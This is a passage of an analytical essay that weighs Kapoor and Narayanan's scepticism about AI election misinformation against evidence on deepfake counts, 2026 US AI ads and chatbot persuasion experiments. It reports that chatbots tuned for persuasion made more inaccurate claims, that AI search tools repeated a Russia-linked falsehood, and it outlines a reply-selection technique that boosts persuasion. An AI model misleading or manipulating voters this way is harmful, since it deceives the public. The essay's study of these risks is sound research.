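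The half-and-half split depends on how likely each type of case was to enter the database. If observers caught one in five deceptive uses and four in five open ones, the 35 deceptive political cases would represent 175, the 39 others would represent about 49, and the true deceptive share would be 78%. But the bias could also run the other way, because the press is more likely to cover a deepfake that impersonates a president than one that translates a speech. If observers caught half the deceptive uses and a tenth of the open ones, the deceptive share would be only 15%. Without information on these rates, the one-half figure for WIRED's list can't be applied to the year's elections as a whole.

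Selection affects the cost estimates more predictably. Crude fakes are easier to spot than good ones and presumably cheaper to reproduce without AI, so a list of detected fakes will tend to make AI look more replaceable than it is.

Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged in a footnote that the small total could mean either that deepfakes were a smaller problem than people had feared or that the database had many gaps. They noted that other lists were similar in size. The German Marshall Fund, a policy institute, had a list of 133 entries, though it had started collecting them in September 2023.

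Similar totals are weak evidence that a list is complete, since two projects that draw on the same news will find many of the same cases. The overlap between the lists would be more informative, but the essay doesn't report it. Biologists estimate an animal population by marking and releasing one sample, then counting how many marked animals turn up in the next. By the same method, if lists of 78 and 133 cases share *m* cases, the estimated total is 78 × 133/*m*. An overlap of 70 would suggest about 150 cases in all, and an overlap of 20 about 520. The method assumes that the lists cover the same period and were compiled independently. Neither is true of these two, and shared news sources would make the estimate too low, but it would still test the claim better than comparing totals.

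Comments on the newsletter post also mentioned AI images purporting to show disaster relief collapsing, which Republican politicians had begged constituents to stop sharing. The security technologist Bruce Schneier told PolitiFact that AI had not driven the false stories about federal relief after Hurricanes Helene and Milton. Those stories had spread widely without it. But the example shows a weakness in counting cases, since a count can give many images the same weight as a single robocall.

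Precautions by AI companies and states may also explain the low number. Meta and OpenAI said their tools had rejected hundreds of thousands of requests for images of the candidates, and 16 states had passed laws on AI in elections. Daniel Schiff, one of the Purdue researchers, thought such precautions had helped. If so, the 2024 count partly reflects restrictions on the most popular tools. Kapoor and Narayanan thought the deeper reasons lay in people's demand for misinformation, and did not expect better technology to make a difference. They recalled that retouched photographs had caused similar alarm a century earlier, and that a 1912 bill in Congress would have made it a crime to edit someone's photograph without consent.

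### American political advertising in 2026

The next US election was a harder test of their view. The Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that tracks political advertising, began counting ads that campaigns and other groups had made or enhanced with AI. Its researchers looked for AI disclaimers, followed news reports and checked ads that their coders had flagged. They took spending estimates from the tracking firm AdImpact. *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (Wesleyan Media Project, 2026) gave the first results on 28 May, and *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (Wesleyan Media Project, 2026) updated them on 4 September. The October figures come from *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026).

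| Count in 2026 | AI ads found | Spending | Average per ad | From Republican or conservative sponsors | With an AI disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | 33 | $19.7 million | $597,000 | 70% | 48% |
| September | 164 | just under $80 million | about $490,000 | 80% | 31% |
| October | 220 | $137 million | about $620,000 | 81% | 27% |

After the election, Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, reported a higher total from the journalism institute Poynter but gave no number of ads. The new total, described as more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure, is probably a later version of the same count. Wesleyan had found less than $50,000 of such spending in the 2024 cycle, and $187 million is about 3,700 times $50,000.

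Some of the growth comes from better searching. Wesleyan's coders had only just begun to look at ads in May, and the researchers called the tracking a new line of analysis, so they may have searched the 2024 ads less thoroughly. They also say every total is an undercount, because no federal rule requires disclosure and nobody can see from a finished ad that a chatbot drafted the script. Neither problem is likely to account for a rise from $50,000 to $187 million. The $187 million was still less than 3% of all advertising in the cycle, which the Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races in Kansas, Iowa, Michigan, Nebraska* (2026) put above $7 billion by late October.

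Spending per ad is good evidence for the authors' claim about distribution. AdImpact's figures cover airtime and online placement, and AI makes neither cheaper. A replacement ad that cost $500 to produce would add 0.1% to September's average of $490,000, and even a conventional shoot at $50,000 would add only about 10%. For a typical advertiser in Wesleyan's count, then, the saving on production can't have determined whether to run an ad at all. Spending varies widely, though, and production costs matter more to a group with $5,000 to spend than to one with $5 million.

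Yet airtime was also expensive in 2024, when campaigns bought almost none for AI ads. AI did not make it cheaper to reach voters, so something else must explain why some campaigns now pay to show such ads. The tools had improved, and Greenwood notes that they suit ad-makers who work to tight deadlines. Attitudes had also shifted. In November 2025, the Center for Democracy & Technology, a policy group, had found that campaigns were wary of a backlash. Its analyst Isabel Linzer later told PolitiFact that the Trump administration's regular use of AI imagery had helped to make it normal.

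Wesleyan's count can't be compared directly with the 39 deceptive cases of 2024, because Wesleyan did not code for deception. Disclaimers are a poor substitute, because a labelled ad can still mislead and an unlabelled cartoon may fool nobody. Walker (2026), in *More Than $137 Million Has Been Spent on AI-Generated Political Ads*, reports that one ad without a disclaimer, for Governor Kathy Hochul's opponents in New York, did show an invented scene, in which she walked with Mayor Zohran Mamdani and reminded him not to say "affordable".

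### Could a few hundred dollars replace the Talarico ads?

The ads against James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the US Senate in Texas, are harder to reconcile with the authors' cost estimate than any example they discussed from the 2024 database. In June 2026 the conservative group Citizens for Sanity released six ads within several days. In one, a lifelike Talarico appeared to wear a dress and sing a version of "My Favorite Things" about changing children's gender. In another he was a dishevelled street preacher with a sign reading "God is nonbinary". Tuquero (2026), in *AI ads skewed Talarico’s words and positions*, counted roughly 1.4 million impressions on Facebook (the number of times the ads appeared on a screen). The group spent six figures on the campaign, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI deepfake ads invade midterm election campaigns* (2026).

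These ads mix parody, distortion and falsehood, so they don't fit well into the study's two categories. Few viewers can have thought that Talarico really sang the song, so a coder might call it satire. But its lyrics imply that he wants to change every child's gender, although he had said in an interview that he opposed gender reassignment surgery for minors. A third ad showed him rolling out a welcome mat at the border. He had called for a "giant welcome mat", but also for a lock on the door, which the ad left out. Kapoor and Narayanan would class that omission as slanted framing rather than misinformation.

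Adrian Shelley of the advocacy group Public Citizen told PolitiFact that such scenes would once have needed "a full movie studio", and that few candidates would have bothered for something still easy to recognise as fake. That may be an exaggeration, but a few hundred dollars would hardly pay for a convincing double, a costume, a singer and a film crew. The staged hit-and-run video was cheap partly because the actor played a stranger. To make the Talarico ads with an actor, a producer would have to find someone who looked and sounded like a particular politician, then film that person in several settings within days. A small group could not have afforded this, though Citizens for Sanity perhaps could have.

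Other ads used an AI-generated Talarico to deliver largely genuine material. The National Republican Senatorial Committee had him recite his own old social media posts, with a label that The Express Tribune (2026) described as easy to miss. His Republican opponent, Ken Paxton, ran an ad that combined real remarks and altered some of the wording. An editor could put the real quotations on screen with a voice-over for very little money, so the lifelike version may not have been worth having. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told Axios in *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* that Paxton would probably have done better to present the quotes on their own, because so many voters distrust AI.

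The philosopher Cailin O'Connor suggested to Axios that people may think worse of a politician after seeing a fake that they know to be fake. If she is right, a caption with the same information is not a full substitute for a fake video. Kapoor and Narayanan estimated the cost of similar content but did not measure whether it would have affected voters in the same way.

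## Demand for misinformation and the persuasive power of AI

Kapoor and Narayanan doubted that a more lifelike fake would win many more votes, because they thought a fake's success depended mostly on its audience. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay on the 78 deepfakes, they treated misinformation as a market. Partisans, governments and people who profit from clicks supply it, and people looking for claims that fit their worldview create the demand. They wrote that almost every remedy so far had targeted supply, and that people alarmed about AI were repeating the mistake.

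On this account, a false story succeeds mainly with people who already agree with its message. They are less sceptical of it, and some will share it even if they know it is false. Quality hardly matters to them, so even footage from a video game can be effective. People on the other side will be "extremely hard to convince", with or without AI. If AI produces more fakes, they compete for the same attention, and most go to a small group of partisans who already consume a lot of misinformation.

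Kapoor and Narayanan thought this applied best to close races in polarised countries, where the main parties can reach voters about equally well and voters already have all the (mis)information they want. An American presidential election fits that description better than a party primary, where voters can't rely on party loyalty and fewer messages compete with a fake. In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, a review of AI and elections, Simon and Altay (2025) similarly conceded that AI content could have more effect where little other information circulates, though they saw no reason why it should be more effective there than other false content.

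The argument is also about changing votes, but misinformation can do harm without changing any. Lawrence Norden of the Brennan Center for Justice said in an interview for Tech Policy Press' *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* that election officials increasingly face threats of violence because of misinformation, and that AI plays some part in this. The people who make such threats are presumably already convinced, so more misinformation wouldn't change their votes, but it may still make them more dangerous.

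Kapoor and Narayanan also pointed to earlier alarms. The 1912 photo-editing bill died in the Senate. People feared a wave of AI misinformation when OpenAI announced GPT-2 in 2019, before the 2020 US election, when Meta released LLaMA in 2023, and when AI image editing arrived on smartphones in 2024. Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that the predicted wave failed to come each time. Simon and Altay call this pattern the "Sisyphean cycle of technology panics", a term from the researcher Amy Orben.

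Past false alarms are a good reason to doubt the next one if the new technology resembles the old. Voters can look at or read retouched photographs, GPT-2 articles and smartphone edits, but none of these can respond to their objections.

### How little campaigns change votes

Some of the best evidence about who sees foreign propaganda comes from the 2016 US election. In *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users several times during the election campaign and checked their feeds for posts from Russian accounts. One percent of the users accounted for 70% of the exposures. Strong Republicans had about nine times as many Russian posts in their feeds as Democrats or independents. In the last month of the election campaign, the average user's feed contained about 4 Russian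 posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians.

Eady and colleagues then compared each person's preference in April with their vote in November. They estimated that exposure changed the vote for Trump by −0.18 percentage points, with a 90% interval from −1.15 to 0.78. A large effect is therefore unlikely, but a small one is harder to exclude. A small effect could have mattered in Wisconsin, which Trump won by only 0.77 points, although Hillary Clinton would have needed to win other states too. The researchers stress that their data are observational and cover only Twitter, so the study can't measure the effects of Russia's hacking or its posts elsewhere.

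Their results fit the demand argument well but don't test all of it. The heaviest consumers were strong Republicans, who had little room to move towards Trump, so we can't tell how undecided voters would have reacted if Russia had reached them.

Ordinary campaigns do try to reach undecided voters, and Simon and Altay collected field experiments on how well this works. Kalla and Broockman combined 40 experiments on campaign contact and advertising in US general elections and found an average effect of zero on people's choice of candidate. Their nine new experiments on personal contact also averaged zero. Aggarwal and colleagues showed about 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 ads each over eight months and found only small effects on turnout. Allcott and colleagues removed political ads from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 election and detected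 no effect on turnout or on how people felt about the candidates.

If professionals who spend billions of dollars can barely shift a general election, an anonymous account with a fake video will probably struggle too. Simon and Altay accepted that conversations with language models could change opinions, but in July 2025 they saw little sign that the models were more persuasive than the most effective existing messages.

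### Chatbots that argue back

Two studies published in *Nature* and *Science* in December 2025 tested the exception Narayanan and Kapoor made in 2023 for personalised conversation.

For the *Nature* study, Hause Lin, David Rand and colleagues randomly assigned more than 2,300 Americans to a text conversation with a chatbot that promoted either Harris or Trump, two months before the 2024 US election. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, according to Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*. That was about four times the effect of ads tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections. The pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards him. In similar experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles in 2025, chatbots shifted opposition voters by about 10 points.

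The 3.9-point shift measures movement on the scale, not the share of Trump voters who changed sides. Someone who moves from 20 to 24 would still vote for Trump. The smaller American effect is roughly what Kapoor and Narayanan would expect, since they thought polarised voters had the least room to move. But the 10-point shifts in Canada and Poland are difficult to reconcile with their claim that people on the other side are extremely hard to convince.

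The *Science* study was much larger and looked at policies instead of candidates. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) collected 76,977 responses from British adults who had talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. People rated their agreement with a policy before and after, and the researchers compared them with a control group that had no such conversation. Talking to GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message the same model wrote. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained.

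Narayanan and Kapoor were therefore right to single out conversation, but personalisation contributed very little. When Hackenburg and colleagues gave the models information about the person's views or background, persuasion rose by only 0.43 points on average. Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence raised the average effect by 2.3 points, from 8.3 to 10.6. In the *Nature* experiments, too, chatbots became much less persuasive when the researchers stopped them from using facts.

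Human and automated fact-checkers rated 81% of the chatbots' claims in the *Science* study as accurate overall, but the most persuasive settings produced less accurate claims. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% otherwise. The researchers estimated that a chatbot combining all the most persuasive techniques would shift people who initially disagreed by 26.5 points, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

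The falsehoods seem to have been a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. This partly supports the authors' view that propaganda does not depend on fabrication to be effective. The result is less reassuring for voters, who come away with false beliefs whether or not the falsehoods persuaded them.

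The techniques don't require a frontier model either. Hackenburg and colleagues had a small version of Llama write at least 12 replies at each turn. They trained a second model to predict which reply would change the person's mind most, and sent that one. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 to 9 points, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Because that Llama model is open-weight, a chatbot company's rules would not stop a propagandist from doing the same.

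By 2026 the best models were also more persuasive than skilled people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 with several groups of human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. One group was made up of 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who helped choose the topics and spent about eight paid hours preparing. The debaters shifted opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI shifted them by 4.6 points more. Among people who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the human groups.

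Speed explains most of the difference. The debaters wrote about 54 words per reply and took 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and it only tied with debaters who had practised against it. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no bearing on whether people thought their partner had made things up.

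The effects had mostly faded when the researchers surveyed many of the same people again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. A campaign would therefore do best to hold its conversations shortly before election day, when other campaigns are competing for the same voters.

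*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, in two survey experiments, seven leading models shifted attitudes more than standard campaign ads did. The models were considerably better at arguing for the Democratic position on an issue than for the Republican one.

In their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own self-interest. The 2026 experiments come close to testing this. In one of them, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to either an AI or a professional fundraiser. Compared with a neutral chat, the fundraisers increased donations by about 7 pence per person and the AI by about 21 pence.

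Trained people clearly lost that contest, but giving away a few pence is hardly acting against one's interests, and changing one's mind about a policy requires no sacrifice. The prediction still stands, but it covers much less than the fear about elections, because a vote also requires little sacrifice from the voter. The two have not returned to the subject at length. None of the later posts on AI as Normal Technology's front page in April 2026 mentioned elections or persuasion in the title.

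### Getting people to talk to a chatbot

Nearly everyone in these experiments was taking part in a paid survey. Voters at home can ignore the chatbot, and Rand himself called getting people to engage a high bar to clear. This is a new form of the distribution bottleneck, since a chatbot can't persuade people who never talk to it.

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, estimated the cost of persuading people with chatbots. In two experiments with 10,417 people, they found chatbots about as persuasive as real campaign videos. They then spent $199.74 on Meta ads inviting people to talk to a chatbot and got 55 conversations, or $3.68 each including computing costs. If a conversation shifts opinion by a lasting 5 points, as in their first experiment, 20 conversations produce one extra supporter, at a cost of $74.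 Paying people to take part lowered the cost to between $48 and $53.

For comparison, they estimated that a campaign video costs $100 per persuaded voter. They assumed that each viewing costs 5 cents and that a video has only 1% of its experimental effect in real life, because people pay less attention, so one viewing in 2,000 persuades a voter.

This comparison depends heavily on the 1%, the lowest estimate from the 12 experts Chen and colleagues consulted. Using the median estimate, 14%, would cut the cost of the video to about $7 per voter. They made no similar downward adjustment for the chatbot. If its effect were half as large outside a survey, its cost would rise from $74 to about $147. It is therefore impossible to tell from their figures which method is cheaper.

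The evidence on the response rate is stronger. Of 8,253 people who saw an ad offering $1 to talk with a chatbot, 73 (less than 1%) wrote at least two messages. Chen and colleagues calculated that if the chatbot persuaded people as much as it did in the experiment, showing the ad to half of American adults would win about 57,000 votes nationwide.

That assumption is probably too generous. In the 2026 experiments, professional canvassers moved opinions by 6.9 points in paid text conversations, but in the field experiments that Simon and Altay cite, personal contact had no effect on votes in general elections on average. These results are compatible because opinions on a policy are easier to change than a choice between well-known candidates. Together, they suggest that the AI's 13-point effect would be much smaller in a real campaign.

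Chen and colleagues expected the risk to grow as more people used chatbots, and hundreds of millions now talk to one every week. But most of them use ChatGPT or a similar product, which campaigns and foreign governments don't control. The companies that run these products could persuade users without recruiting them. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that these companies could gain power because they decide which positions their models will argue for. The reply that people must first choose to talk to a chatbot is therefore much weaker when applied to the companies that make them.

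Outsiders can also get their claims into other people's chatbots. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a probably AI-generated video falsely accused James Talarico of misconduct. Jessica Brandt wrote in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* (2026) that Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated falsehoods from the video, which had links to Russia. Brandt, who used to direct the US government's centre on foreign influence, argued that a chatbot can lend such a claim more credibility than any social media post. People who ask a chatbot about a rumour have already chosen to talk to it, and unlike the willing partisans in the demand argument, they may be checking the claim because they doubt it. But repeating a falsehood is very different from making a nine-minute argument packed with evidence, and nobody has measured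 how many voters the repeated falsehoods persuaded.

Campaigns can also start chatbot conversations with voters by text message. Bayar (2026), in *Political Campaigns Are Using Generative AI for Conversations with Voters*, describes campaigns' growing use of chatbots and warns that the chatbots may give voters false information or make promises the candidate doesn't endorse. American campaigns already send billions of texts each election cycle, so they don't need to buy an ad to reach voters this way. But voters would have to keep replying for a chatbot to have an effect close to the one measured in experiments.

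### Institutions, disclosure and the liar's dividend

Because they saw demand as the main problem, Kapoor and Narayanan doubted that rules about AI would help much. They blamed political polarisation, which makes people distrust the media, and the collapse of newspapers' income as advertising moved online. They agreed with the historian Sam Lebovic that improving public information is part of the larger task of strengthening democratic institutions, and wrote that no "targeted regulation" could solve the problem quickly. They suggested that worrying about AI might even be comforting, because it makes a hard problem seem to have a neat solution. Simon and Altay likewise fear that the focus on AI distracts people from threats such as voter disenfranchisement and the intimidation of election officials.

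These are reasons to do more than regulate AI, but they aren't strong reasons against a modest rule. Rebuilding local journalism could take decades, and in the meantime a state can pass a disclosure law requiring political advertisers to label AI-made material.

The evidence that labels reduce persuasion is poor. Chen and colleagues had their chatbot introduce itself as a human to some people and as an AI to others, and it was equally persuasive either way. Labeling a chatbot doesn't change its arguments, but viewers can learn from a label on a realistic video that the scene never happened. The case for disclosure is therefore stronger for ads like the one that showed Kathy Hochul walking with Zohran Mamdani than for chatbots. Political advertisers are also easier to identify and fine than covert propagandists, and most of their known AI ads in 2026 carried no disclaimer.

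Kapoor and Narayanan's best objection is that a law about AI would not cover the slowed-down video of Kamala Harris, which misled people in the same way. A law against showing candidates in invented scenes, regardless of the technology used, would meet this objection, but in the United States it would raise harder free speech questions than a labeling requirement does.

AI Snake Oil does accept that AI has made one political harm worse, the liar's dividend. It listed this among the "real dangers" of synthetic media, then set it aside as a separate problem from misinformation. None of its main arguments applies here, because a politician who calls a real recording fake doesn't need to make or distribute a deepfake, or to persuade anyone with one. The public only needs to know that convincing fakes exist. Demand does still matter, since supporters will be the readiest to believe the denial.

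By September 2026, experts were worried about this as well as about voters falling for fakes, according to Walker (2026) in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*. Simon and Altay cite an analysis of studies from 40 countries which found that people are good at spotting false news but too sceptical of true news. If that is right, more doubt could do more damage than more fakes. Simon adds in *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy* that trust could suffer if people think politicians are using AI to meddle with elections, even if they rarely do. Exaggerated warnings about deepfakes could therefore increase the liar's dividend, so the authors' scepticism has some practical value.

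The liar's dividend also weakens their case against provenance labels, which AI as Normal Technology dismissed as solving a non-problem. A journalist with a genuine recording of a politician has to prove that it is real, and a certificate from the camera would help even if propagandists ignore the standard. The authors' other worry, that people may disbelieve honest media without a label, is more serious here, because a witness with an old phone would then have even more trouble proving that a recording was genuine.
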